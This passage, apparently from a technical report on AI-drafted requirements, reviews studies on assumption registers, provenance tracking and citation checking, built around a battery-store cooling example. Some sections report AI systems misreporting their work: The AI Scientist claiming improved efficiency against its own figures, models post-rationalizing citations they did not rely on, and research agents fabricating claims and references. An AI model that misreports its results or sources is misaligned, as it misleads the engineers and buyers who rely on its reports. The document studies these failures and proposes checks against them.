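|---|---|---|---|
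| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The 4.7% doesn't measure carelessness, because an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody gave it. The first column is more useful because it shows that most runs without a goal fail to finish, which somebody will probably investigate, while runs without the constraints finish as often as usual. The agents also rarely asked about constraints. Huang and colleagues estimate that even if every question had brought complete information, only 3.2% of those runs would have succeeded.

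### Writing the rules down first

Onagh and Nayebi tested whether people can prevent such failures by making requirements more explicit. Their 72 participants had all taken courses in requirements engineering. Each used the free version of ChatGPT-4o to write a small Python program that either suggested meeting times or checked whether there were enough resources to meet a set of requests. Everyone working on the same program got the same short description.

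One group of 24 started straight away. A second group first filled in a light template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third group's template also included functional requirements, invariants (properties that must hold in every valid run), prohibited behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

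| Result | No template | Light template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failed tests | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Failure rate on tests for unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Failure rate on tests for invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Predicted minus actual pass rate, in points | +23 | +6 | −22 |

The light template reduced failures by 8.7% and the full one by 47.2%. The full template reduced failures caused by unsupported assumptions by 59.5%, while the light template barely reduced them, even though it had a line for assumptions. Asking people to list their assumptions seems to help much less than asking what must always hold, what must never happen and what to do in unusual cases.

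The full template supplied no facts, since its users wrote the rules themselves from the same description as everyone else. The researchers based the hidden tests partly on "plausible domain rules", so the template probably helped people think of the same rules as the researchers. For the battery store, it might prompt someone to ask how hot the hottest afternoon of the year gets. If that person believed the answer was 40 °C, they would write that false value explicitly into the template.

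Participants without a template overestimated their programs' pass rate by about 23 points. Those with the full template underestimated it by 22 points, which is a safer error. The results for individual parts of a specification are harder to use. Acceptance criteria were associated with more failures, which Onagh and Nayebi attribute to harder specifications. A simpler explanation is that the light template, as printed, has a line for acceptance criteria and the full one does not.

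The participants then had to add a new rule, such as no Friday meetings starting after 15:00. Eight of the 72 revised programs failed tests they had passed before: two without a template, two with the light template and four with the full one. The paper calls the full group's regressions shallower, which is true only compared with the light group. The reported averages imply that affected programs lost about one test each in the full group, four or five in the light group, and about one in the group without a template. Eight cases are too few to show which approach handles change best.

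The tasks took less than an hour, and only one of the 72 programs passed every hidden test. The groups differed clearly in the main comparison, but the full template's advantage was no longer statistically significant in an adjusted model after correction for multiple comparisons. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may fill gaps more sensibly.

### Getting the model to list its assumptions

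*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites research showing that models often point out an ambiguity when asked about it, but otherwise answer without mentioning it. It therefore makes sense to ask models about ambiguities. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) presents a tool that does this for generated programs.

Wu counts a choice as a hidden assumption if the request does not state it, the program behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also satisfy the request but change the program's behavior. One of Wu's examples is a request to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. A seven-line program returned the numbers' positions instead of their values, stopped at the first matching pair, and returned an empty list if there was none. The request called for none of these choices. The benchmark's 180 programs averaged 3.8 hidden assumptions and fewer than 11 lines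 each.

To extract them, the tool gives a model the request and the finished program. The model must list every decision the request did not require and name a realistic alternative for each. It then turns the list into records with a description, a reason, a severity and a confidence score. A separate step links each record to the lines of code that depend on it. Asking for an alternative is also useful in requirements, because "the site maximum could be 47 °C" gives a reviewer something specific to check.

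The tool's best combination of open models had an F1 score of 0.816, which balances the share of assumptions found against the share of listed items that are right. For that score, an item counted as right if it named the right category of decision, such as error handling. When items had to identify the actual decision, the score fell to 0.662. At that level, about a third of the known assumptions are missing from the list and about a third of its items are wrong. Some of the wrong items are invented, such as a claim that login tokens expire after an hour in a program with no expiry rule.

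Even these scores may be too high. GPT-4o produced the reference list of 676 assumptions, and reviewers verified only 109 of them. The reviewers judged assumptions already on the list, so any that GPT-4o had missed would not lower the tool's scores.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, tested much newer models on 50 engineering briefs. The models had to turn each brief into a precise problem for software that calculates where to place material in a part. GPT-6.1-Sol handled 37 briefs correctly without tools for building and checking the geometry, and 44 with them. With the tools, it also delivered more wrong specifications as finished work, because some attempts that would otherwise have failed produced a valid file with the wrong content. All the wrong specifications passed the automatic rules. For example, a support can hold a part firmly,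 as the rules require, but block a direction in which the engineer wanted it to move.

In one version of the test, the agent recorded a source for every value, but neither these source labels nor its free-text notes reliably separated wrong specifications from right ones. This makes sense for misread sources, since a model that misreads a brief will probably label the resulting value as coming from the brief.

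Asking questions worked better, and GPT-6.1-Sol got every brief right when it could ask about unclear points. But the answers came from a program that had the correct specification, whereas a real engineer may not know the answer or may misunderstand the question. The model also asked many questions about briefs that were already complete, which would soon annoy a busy engineer.

### Evidence from critical systems

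Korn and colleagues left out safety-critical software, and Yang and Wang wrote their own briefs. *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (2026) comes closer to critical systems. Five models wrote 84 security requirements for cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for training and testing. After the researchers merged duplicates, 27 remained. Five security experts, including one who specialises in critical infrastructure, rated them highly. Their ratings are good evidence that the requirements are well written and cover the subject, but cannot show whether a temperature in one of them is right for a particular site. Duplicates don't prove that a requirement is correct either, because different models can make the same mistake.

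Models can be inconsistent reviewers. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) compared models' judgements of requirements for engineered systems with those of experts. The models' results varied so much between runs that the study calls single-run evaluations "statistically unreliable". Human reviewers disagree too, and in Korn and colleagues' study, pairs looking for faulty wording agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.21).

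### A procedure and a filled-in register

An assumption register is a project's list of its assumptions. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, keeps a similar list. Its model must record how it interprets a problem before it starts solving it, and later steps refer to the entries they depend on. A team can adapt this to requirements:

1. Before drafting, write down what must always hold, what must never happen and what should happen in unusual cases. For the battery store, include full output on the hottest afternoon.
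2. Tell the model to leave a marked blank wherever the brief gives no value, and to list its questions separately.
3. Give the brief and the finished draft to a second model. Ask it for every statement that the brief does not support, with a realistic alternative for each. Run this more than once and combine the lists.
4. Have a person go through the brief line by line and find each condition in the draft. Restore any that are missing.
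5. Replace each assumption with its alternative and recalculate what depends on it. Keep it in the register if the change would affect a design, an order, a test or a decision.
6. Give each entry an owner and a review date before the first step that would be expensive to undo.

In step 5, changing 40 °C to 47 °C nearly doubles the required cooling capacity, so the assumption stays in the register. This is how the register might look before anyone sizes the cooler:

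| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Outside air at the site never exceeds 40 °C | The cells never produce more than 15 kW of heat | The store must run at full output on the hottest afternoons |
| Author | Model | Model | Project manager |
| Source | Citation in the draft, not yet opened | Supplier's data sheet, which gives 15 kW for new cells | Phone call with the grid operator, no written record |
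| Confidence | Low | Medium | Medium |
| What depends on it | Heat calculation, cooler order, alarm threshold, test plan, investment decision | Heat calculation, cooler order, test plan, investment decision | Cooler order, test plan, income forecast |
| What would show it false | A reading above 40 °C in the site's weather records | A supplier figure above 15 kW for old cells | A contract that limits output in hot weather |
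| Owner | Cooling engineer | Battery engineer | Project manager |
| Review date | 11 January, before the heat calculation | 11 January, before the heat calculation | 1 February, before the cooler order |

The cooling engineer can correct the first entry just by checking the weather records, which show 47 °C. The second entry comes from a real source, but that data sheet covers only new cells, and the requirement applies to cells of any age. The third comes from a person, because people also make assumptions that a model may build on.

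An entry's confidence rating should reflect what someone has checked, however certain the wording sounds. The rating should be high if the entry's owner has opened the source and confirmed that it applies to this site and equipment. Once the owner confirms or corrects a statement, the team can close the entry and keep its history in the provenance record. Requirements calculated from an assumption, such as the alarm threshold, belong in the row for what depends on that assumption.

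### How registers fail

A register can become too long to use. If a specification has 200 requirements with four hidden assumptions each, a complete register has 800 entries. At ten minutes per entry, one review takes 133 hours, and people will probably start approving entries without reading them. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on AI agent security, recommends making critical assumptions visible instead of recording every background belief. The team should identify the critical ones by recalculating, as in step 5, because the model's own severity ratings may be as unreliable as its source tags.

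A short register may contain only the assumptions the model listed. To estimate how many are missing, a team can remove ten known facts from a brief, have the model write a draft, and count how many of the ten gaps appear in the register. If seven appear, a register with 35 other genuine assumptions suggests that there are about 50 such assumptions. The real number will be higher if the team removed facts whose absence is easy to notice.

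Some entries, such as "would be false if conditions differ", are too vague for the owner to check. "A reading above 40 °C" is specific enough to look up. An accurate entry can still have no effect. A buyer might order the cooler even though everyone can see that the site maximum is unconfirmed, so the person who approves the order should have to look at the open entries first.

Warnings can also get lost between the register and the next prompt. In Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, even participants with the full template carried only 60% of what they had specified into their prompts. If an engineer gives the next model the requirements without the register, that model receives 40 °C as an established fact. Putting the register entry's number beside the 40 °C in the requirement makes this less likely.

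The list of what depends on an assumption may be incomplete too. When Wu changed one assumption in each program and had a model rewrite only the lines linked to it, one program in six no longer compiled, usually because other parts of the code also relied on the old choice. A team can test its register in advance with a made-up change, as *Accountable partial understanding* suggests for audits. For example, it could tell the owners that the battery store is moving to a hotter valley, then check whether they notice that this affects the alarm threshold as well as the cooler.

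## Recording where each claim came from

The battery store's register has a row for the source of each assumption and another for everything that depends on it. Someone has to fill in both by hand and may forget something. Provenance is a record of which sources, people, models and operations produced an artifact or claim. A team that collects provenance during the work can look up what belongs in both rows instead of relying on memory.

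### Provenance as a graph

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, has a general format for provenance. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes a history as a graph, a set of items joined by labelled links. The items are of three kinds:

- Entities are things, such as a file, a cooler or a single claim.
- Activities happen over a period of time and use or produce entities. Drafting and calculating are activities.
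- Agents bear some responsibility for an activity or an entity. They can be people, organisations or software, so W3C's term covers much more than AI agents.

There are four main relations. An activity *used* an entity. An entity *was generated by* an activity, *was derived from* another entity and *was attributed to* an agent. The table shows these relations for the battery store, assuming that the AI assistant took its 40 °C figure from a climate table for the wrong town.

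| Entity | Was generated by | That activity used | Was derived from | Was attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site maximum, 40 °C | Drafting | Project brief, climate table | Climate table | AI assistant |
| Cooler capacity, 1 kW per degree | Heat calculation | Site maximum, cell limit, heat output | All three | Cooling engineer |
| Ordered cooler | Purchasing | Cooler capacity, price list | Cooler capacity | Buyer |
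| Alarm threshold, 45 °C | Alarm design | Site maximum | Site maximum | Controls engineer |
| Test plan | Test design | Site maximum, cell limit, heat output | All three | Test engineer |
| Test result, passed | Cooling test | Test plan, ordered cooler | Both | Test engineer |
| Investment decision | Management review | Site maximum, test result | Both | Project manager |

Drafting used both the brief and the climate table, but only the table gave a temperature, so the 40 °C came from the table. W3C illustrates this difference between use and derivation with a painter who mixes a paint but never applies it. The painter used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. The standard does not specify how to establish a derivation, which is hard with AI. A model may have fifty documents in its input when it writes a sentence. Software can log that the model used all fifty, but somebody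 has to judge which of them the sentence came from.

W3C also warns that it is hard to describe the history of something that keeps changing, such as the data behind a daily weather report. The battery store's record should name "the climate table as downloaded on 4 January", because next year's table may have different figures.

### Searching backward and forward

A backward query starts from a result and follows the derivations to its sources. A query on the investment decision leads to the site maximum and the test result. The test result leads to the test plan and the ordered cooler, and both lead back to the site maximum, which comes from the climate table. The requirements, the test plan and the test result therefore all depend on one unchecked table for the outside temperature.

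A forward query starts from a claim and finds everything derived from it. The site maximum links directly to the cooler capacity, the alarm threshold, the test plan and the investment decision. Those items link to the ordered cooler, which a text search would miss, and to the test result. The query does not show which items have to change, since a cooler with spare capacity might still be good enough.

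Both queries can follow the "used" links instead. This finds work whose derivation somebody forgot to record, but it also returns work by everyone who merely had the document open.

### Adding prompts, models and tool calls

An investigator learns little from a record that attributes the site maximum to "AI assistant". *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) extends the W3C model to record each prompt and response, the AI model's name, provider and settings, and each tool's inputs and outputs. Some agent software already logs prompts and responses, but usually separately from the rest of the pipeline. PROV-AGENT puts them in the same graph as the data and calculations around them. Programmers add a one-line marker above each tool and send model calls through a wrapper that records them.

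The example is a workflow modelled on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. A model chooses how to print each layer based partly on its earlier choices, so a mistake in layer 2 can affect every layer above it. If the choice for layer 2 looks odd, a backward query finds the prompt, response and sensor data behind it, and a forward query finds the later choices that depended on it.

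Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. It shows which questions people can ask, but doesn't measure how much the recording slows the work or how often the answers are complete. Their first implementation recorded only an agent's ID and name, although the design has room for the versions of its software and tools. Recording exact versions is useful because a team that discovers that one version of a model often invents temperatures can then list every claim that version produced.

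*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025), a follow-up to *PROV-AGENT*, deals with speed. Its system buffers messages, sends them in batches and runs its own agent on a separate machine. People can question the record in plain language, and a model helps to answer. Because that model can turn a question into the wrong query, users should be able to see the query it ran.

### Choosing what to record

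| Choice | Main cost | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Per file | Very little | Which documents went into this one? |
| Per step | Storage and some computing time | What did the model read, run and write at this point? |
| Per claim | A person or model must link each claim to its source | Which source is behind this number? |
| During the work | Extra load on every run, including those nobody ever questions | What did the system actually read and do? |
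| Afterwards | Analysis time, and the links are estimates | Which source probably influenced this result? |
| Source's address | Almost nothing | Where can I look this up, if the page still exists? |
| Exact passage | More storage, and copies of confidential text | Which words did the model have when it wrote this? |

It is still unknown whether the nonexistent book cited in Deloitte's report was already in the source list before the AI formatted the citations. A record of each step would probably have settled this, while a record of each file would have shown only that Deloitte made the report from a draft and a source list.

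A record of each step can still fail to connect a claim to its evidence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee et al., 2026) discusses a paper by The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes them up. The experiment was meant to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. It increased both accuracy and computation, yet the paper reported improved efficiency. A log could list every program the system ran without linking that conclusion to the computation figures. A record for each claim would need to include that link, and a reader who followed it would see the contradiction.

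Recording steps automatically seems to slow agents only slightly. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a tool that records which programs an agent starts and which files they touch, but not which claim came from which file. The tool lengthened runs by 0.2% to 3.5%. The storage needed depends heavily on how the software saves its history. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) found a 15.7-fold difference in storage between agent set-ups with equal accuracy. Saving the same run in different ways accounted for a 6.7-fold difference, and a compact format still allowed the exact history to be rebuilt.

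Links between claims and sources are harder to get. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do. They point out that even a log of every word would not show whether a source supports a claim, or whether the agent would have acted differently without that source. The first requires a judgement about the text, and the second usually requires rerunning the agent without the source. They therefore recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on reruns and human annotation. For a requirements document, a sensible compromise is to log every step automatically and check links by hand only for claims in the assumption register.

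The exact passage is usually worth storing because web pages change and disappear. Some AI providers return it automatically. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's Citations API, which gives the character position of a cited passage. However, a passage can be too short to reveal an error. "Highest temperature: 40 °C" is an exact quotation from the climate table, but the heading shows that the table is for the wrong town. The record should also include the heading, the address and the date of access.

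### Reconstructing links afterwards

If a team kept its logs but never linked claims to sources, it can try to work out the links later. Searching for matching words is the simplest method, but it fails when a model paraphrases its source. "Never exceeds 40 °C" can become "a mild climate" in a summary and "standard cooling is sufficient" in a design note.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this problem, built mainly to detect whether text from an untrusted source influenced an agent's actions. The tool compares meanings as well as words, and follows information that an agent stores in memory and retrieves days later. If it finds no similar text, it examines whether the action would still have happened with the source removed or replaced by neutral text. This can reveal a source's influence even when none of its wording appears in later documents. For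 example, an agent might skip the heat test after reading a page that says mild sites do not need one.

On 400 test scenarios, the tool found 93.5% of the real links, and 92.1% of the links it reported were real. Its F1 score was 0.928, against 0.522 for an older method that only follows labels along known paths between tools. The analysis averaged 0.25 seconds per step. Cai and colleagues wrote the scenarios themselves to include the kinds of influence their tool is designed to detect, so it may do worse on ordinary engineering documents. It also needs full logs of prompts, tool calls and memory, so a team can't skip recording and reconstruct everything later.

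### Having the model name its sources

A model can also record its sources as it writes. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to attach a record to each sentence of its answers. The record identifies the tool call that supplied the evidence and the relevant part of its output, and classifies the sentence as a quotation, a compression or an inference. The classification helps a reviewer decide how to check the sentence, such as by comparing the words of a quotation or following the reasoning behind an inference.

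To produce training examples, a model given the correct answers wrote such records for 23,655 tasks. Filters then removed 40% of them. One filter deleted the cited evidence and checked whether the answer or its record changed. If nothing changed, the model may not have needed that evidence, or the same information may have been available elsewhere. The 40% is a good reason to check a model's records of its sources, but this ambiguity means it is not an error rate.

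Training on the remaining examples gave a traceability accuracy of 77.5%. A further round of training, in which an answer earned no reward if any of its records failed a check, raised this to 93.6%, and the records had an F1 score of 90.5%. Another AI model did part of the checking, so these figures include its mistakes. Only 78% of the final answers were correct, so some wrong answers must have had records that passed the checks.

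*From Agent Traces to Trust* treats links reported by the model as the weakest kind, below links logged by software and links that a person or another model infers later. A model may cite a passage it did not use or rely on one it never mentions. The provenance record should therefore include who or what made each link. In the battery store, a log can show that the assistant opened the climate table at 10:14, but the claim that the 40 °C comes from that table may rest only on the assistant's own account.

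### Carrying "unverified" forward

The graph can also carry warnings. The usual rule is that each result takes the most cautious label among its inputs. This rule comes from information-flow control, a security method for keeping secret or untrusted data away from places where it could do harm. If the site's maximum temperature is labeled "unverified", so are the cooler capacity and the order calculated from it. The buyer then sees a warning on the order, even though the order lists no temperature.

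Models should not be responsible for passing labels on. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) sent claims without enough evidence through chains of five small open models. Each model had to write a "verified summary" for the next, although none received new evidence. The models passed on only text in one condition, while in the other each claim came with its support status, source, evidence and history.

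| Chain | Claims with original meaning after five stages, text only | With provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Same model at every stage | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |

Part of the improvement may come from the format. The models with provenance filled in a form with a separate field for the claim, which probably encouraged them to copy it, and Cao and Dou did not test the form by itself. The models also dropped some of the provenance. In the mixed chain, the fourth model returned a complete record only 64.6% of the time. Ordinary software can copy a label from one stage to the next without this risk. Preserving a claim's meaning also does not make the claim true, since a false 40 °C would have arrived unchanged too.

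A bigger problem is that labels accumulate. Suppose 5% of all source claims are unverified and each document draws on 20 of them. The chance that a document contains at least one unverified claim is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A decision paper based on ten such documents, each with different sources, will almost certainly have the label. AI can spread labels even faster. Under the cautious rule described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a model's response takes on the labels of everything in its input. If a model reads the whole requirements document before writing the plan for the fire exits, the plan is labelled "unverified" because the document contains an unverified air temperature. Once nearly every page has the same warning, people will probably stop reading it.

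In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this build-up, known as label creep, in networks of agents that could gain labels but never lose them. Labels spread less when there were more agents, when agents could communicate directly, and when a few agents did all the sensitive work. But they still spread in an ideal network with only the connections each task needed. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to remove labels. The simulation used labels for secret data and no language models, but "unverified" labels would build up in the same way under the same rule.

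There are several ways to keep the number of labels manageable:

- Label single claims instead of whole documents. The fire-exit plan then stays clean unless it uses the temperature.
- Find out which parts of the input influenced a response, then have the model write it again from those parts alone. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes this approach, which gives the new response fewer labels but requires extra model calls.
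- Let a named person approve a claim for a particular purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this endorsement. When the cooling engineer has checked the weather records and entered 47 °C, the new figure needs no warning, but the old cooler order keeps its label until someone recalculates it.
- Name the claim in the warning. "Depends on the unconfirmed site maximum, register entry 1" gives a manager something to check, while "contains unverified information" does not.

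### What a complete record can miss

A claim can be false even when the record of where it came from is accurate. In the battery store, the assistant opened a climate table for the wrong town, and the calculations used the table's figure of 40 °C. A backward query finds the table in seconds, but a person still has to notice that the town is wrong. Even a working citation often doesn't support its claim. In tests of research agents by Onweller and colleagues, sources supported only 39% to 77% of the claims that leading models cited them for.

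Recording provenance works better against invented figures because they have no source to link to. Wang and colleagues judged provenance the most direct control in 20 of their 95 failed runs.

The graph also has gaps wherever work leaves the recorded system. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) points out that claims are easier to trace in a knowledge base that models maintain, because every step that transforms a claim is known and software can record it. In an engineering project, someone may read 40 °C on a screen and type it into a spreadsheet, leaving no recorded link between the two. Teams should look for such gaps first in spreadsheets, emails and phone calls.

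Someone may also change the record after a failure. *From Agent Traces to Trust* reviewed tracing systems and found none described as protecting their records from later changes. A buyer investigating a contractor's mistake would therefore have to trust the contractor's log, unless the buyer had received a copy during the work.

No benchmark in the review tests the whole chain from source to final result. The review covers only a selection of the literature, but its finding fits the studies above, each of which measures only one aspect, such as speed, storage or the accuracy of links. A team can run its own small test by choosing ten figures from a decision paper and asking someone outside the project to trace each to its original source. The number of figures traced shows how complete the record is, and the time taken shows whether anyone will use it under pressure. Rasheed and colleagues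 also propose measuring the effort an audit takes, since people will rarely search a record if each claim takes a day.

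## Checking that citations support the claims

Once a team has traced a claim to its source, it has six checks to make. A program can run the first two on every citation because they take few resources.

| Check | How to do it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the link open? | Request the page | The server reports that the page is missing |
| Did the source ever exist? | Search a web archive or library catalogue | Nobody wrote the cited book |
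| Is it the right source? | Compare its title, date and place with those in the text | The climate table is for the wrong town |
| Is it on the topic? | Read the title and summary | A page about battery fires, cited for the weather |
| Does the passage support the claim? | Compare every number and condition | 40 °C is the average July maximum, but the claim is "never exceeds" |
| Did the system rely on it? | Change the source and run the system again | The draft gives 40 °C whatever the source contains |

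Skipping a check can be costly. The battery store's climate table would pass every check except the third.

### Dead links and invented ones

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) automates the first two checks. Its program requests each page and, if that fails, looks for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The paper calls a dead link stale if the archive has a copy and hallucinated if it has none.

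They tested ten models, including two deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% had no saved copy. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, meaning they had once worked, so the agent had probably found them in an outdated search index. Four other OpenAI models produced no stale links, which suggests that they made up the addresses of their dead links, though each had fewer than 40.

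Rao and colleagues describe their rates of hallucinated links as lower bounds, but their method can also overcount, because it treats a real page as hallucinated if the page has gone offline and the archive has no copy. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, at first counted temporary refusals from busy servers as missing papers, which inflated the number of fabricated citations more than tenfold. A checker should therefore retry a failed request before it reports a source as missing.

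Models can replace most of their dead links if they have a tool for checking them. With a tool that Rao and colleagues built, GPT-5.1 reduced its share of dead links from 16.0% to 0.6%. But the tool only tests whether a page opens. A model looking for any working link could easily pick a page that doesn't support the claim, so a replacement still needs all the other checks.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

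In one of Jeong's examples, a model wrote that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited an article by its number in PubMed, a database of medical research. The number leads to a real article about eyes that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right. The model had also named the correct trial, so a reader could have caught the mistake just by comparing titles.

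OpenBioRQ is a collection of 12,553 unsolved questions in biomedicine. Jeong gave three models tools for searching medical databases and collected 4,863 citations from their answers. More than 99% led to a real record. Jeong then used an AI model as a judge to compare each claim with the title and abstract of the cited paper. The judge found that 15.9% of the papers did not support the claim. With a judge from another company, the share was 10.6%. Jeong calls these "wrong-paper" citations, but the label also covers cases where a model cited the right paper but misread it.

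Jeong also had a model write reference answers for the questions. Nearly all of their citations led to real papers, but about 74% of those papers did not support the claims they were cited for. Anyone who had graded other models against these answers would have treated the errors as correct.

A source can be on the right topic and still contradict the claim it is cited for. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a report that cites a calculus textbook for the claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function, is a finite sum. The textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums.

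Onweller and colleagues measured this gap in reports by 14 models on 130 research questions. Their program matched each sentence to its citations and downloaded the cited pages. A judge decided separately whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the eleven proprietary models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of claims. A reader who opens the links and skims the pages will therefore miss most of the errors.

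Citations supported claims less often as agents searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They report the average fall as about 42%, but it is about 42 percentage points. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls. Onweller and colleagues suspect that too much material overwhelms the models. But a report based on two searches probably also makes fewer and simpler claims, which would be easier to support.

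Letting the model read more of each source may help. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), the share of a small model's cited claims that had support rose from 45% to 58% when the model saw 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of cited claims that their sources support. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that have one supporting them. If a report cites sources for 16 of the 20 claims that need them, and those sources support nine of the claims, its precision is 9/16, or 56%, and its recall is 9/20, or 45%.

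precision = 9 ÷ 16 = 56%

recall = 9 ÷ 20 = 45%

The four claims without a source lower recall but leave precision unchanged. If the writer deletes the seven bad citations and keeps the claims, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 45%. The report then looks better but has no more evidence than before, so a buyer who asks for only one of these figures should ask for recall.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, ICLR 2026) measures "thoroughness" instead of recall. In August 2025, the researchers put 303 questions to public search and research systems and had a judge compare every statement in an answer with every source the answer listed. Their "citation accuracy" is precision, counted per citation. Thoroughness is the share of all supporting sources that the system cited. If three listed sources support a statement and the answer cites one of them, the statement has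 full recall but a thoroughness of one third.

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. You.com's ARI research agent listed about 199 sources per answer and scored 97% on thoroughness but 39% on accuracy. Microsoft's Copilot scored 13% on thoroughness and 62% on accuracy. The abstract of *DeepTRACE* puts the accuracy of deep research modes at 40% to 80%. GPT-5 with ordinary web search reached only 31%.

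### Why the published figures differ

| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Dead links with no saved copy | 3–13% |
| Jeong | Citations that lead to no real record | 0.7% |
| Jeong | Real papers that do not support the claim | 15.9% or 10.6%, depending on the judge |
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited claims with support, proprietary models | 39–77% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations with support, deep research modes | 40–80% |

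Jeong's models probably invented few sources because their tools returned article numbers that the models only had to copy. One of the three, GLM-5.1, still invented about 15% of its identifiers, mostly clinical trial numbers that it gave from memory. The models that Rao and colleagues tested cited pages from across the web, and some of their "hallucinated" links may be real pages that the archive missed.

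The studies' results on support differ largely because they treat partial support differently. In Jeong's table, 37.4% of citations fully support their claims, 46.7% support them in part, and 15.9% do not support them. (The paper's text gives 28.1% for partial support, which does not match the table.) Onweller and colleagues fail a claim if its facts are missing from the source or uncertain. Under a rule that strict, Jeong's models might do no better than the worst of the proprietary models.

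Onweller and colleagues also assume that a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it. If the writer meant the citation only for the last sentence, the others count as badly sourced when they are actually unsourced. This lowers the measured precision even though the report is the same.

Newer models have replaced the ones in all four studies, so a team should measure its own system and write down its rules for partial support and for which sentences a citation covers.

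### Correct citations that the system did not rely on

A citation supports a claim if the cited source backs it up, and it is faithful if the system also relied on that source to make the claim. Many papers call both properties "faithfulness", so readers have to check which one a reported number measures.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. A model that learned the answer in training writes "Berlin", then searches its documents and cites one that supports it. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

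It does no harm in the case of Berlin. But suppose the battery store's assistant had settled on 40 °C from memory and then searched for a page with the same figure. Even a page about the right town would be weak evidence, because the assistant might have passed over three others that gave 47 °C.

A citation looks the same whether or not the model relied on the cited document, so researchers test reliance by changing the documents. Wallat and colleagues took a few words from a model's answer, added them to a document the model had not cited for that statement, and asked the question again. Among the answers that repeated the statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was random and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited.

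Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a small open model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

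They also added a control that Wallat and colleagues lacked, running the same test without the planted words. This control mattered most when the answer already cited the altered passage for another sentence. The model cited such passages every time without the planted words and in 79% to 90% of runs with them, so the planted words did not explain the high rate. In the main test, where the model had not cited the passage for that claim, the planted words moved 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model did no better. Their developers had rewarded them for correct answers but never for citing the source they used.

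A citation that moves to the new passage does not prove post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan point out that this passage does contain the planted words, so a model told to answer from the passages may just be following instructions.

Wallat and colleagues mention another condition for a faithful citation, which suggests a more direct test. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited source, the answer should change, or the system should turn to other evidence. A team could edit its copy of the climate table to read 38 °C and run the assistant again. If the draft still cites the table for 40 °C, the assistant is not relying on the table.

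### Where false claims enter a research run

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, followed six research agents through repeated rounds of planning, searching and summarising. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions. They checked each claim against the documents the agent had retrieved, and labelled it fabricated if none of them supported it, or misattributed if one did but the agent had cited another.

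The agents fabricated 10% to 15% of claims and misattributed 7% to 21%, depending on the agent. An editor may be able to fix a misattributed claim by changing the citation, but has to find new evidence for a fabricated claim or remove it.

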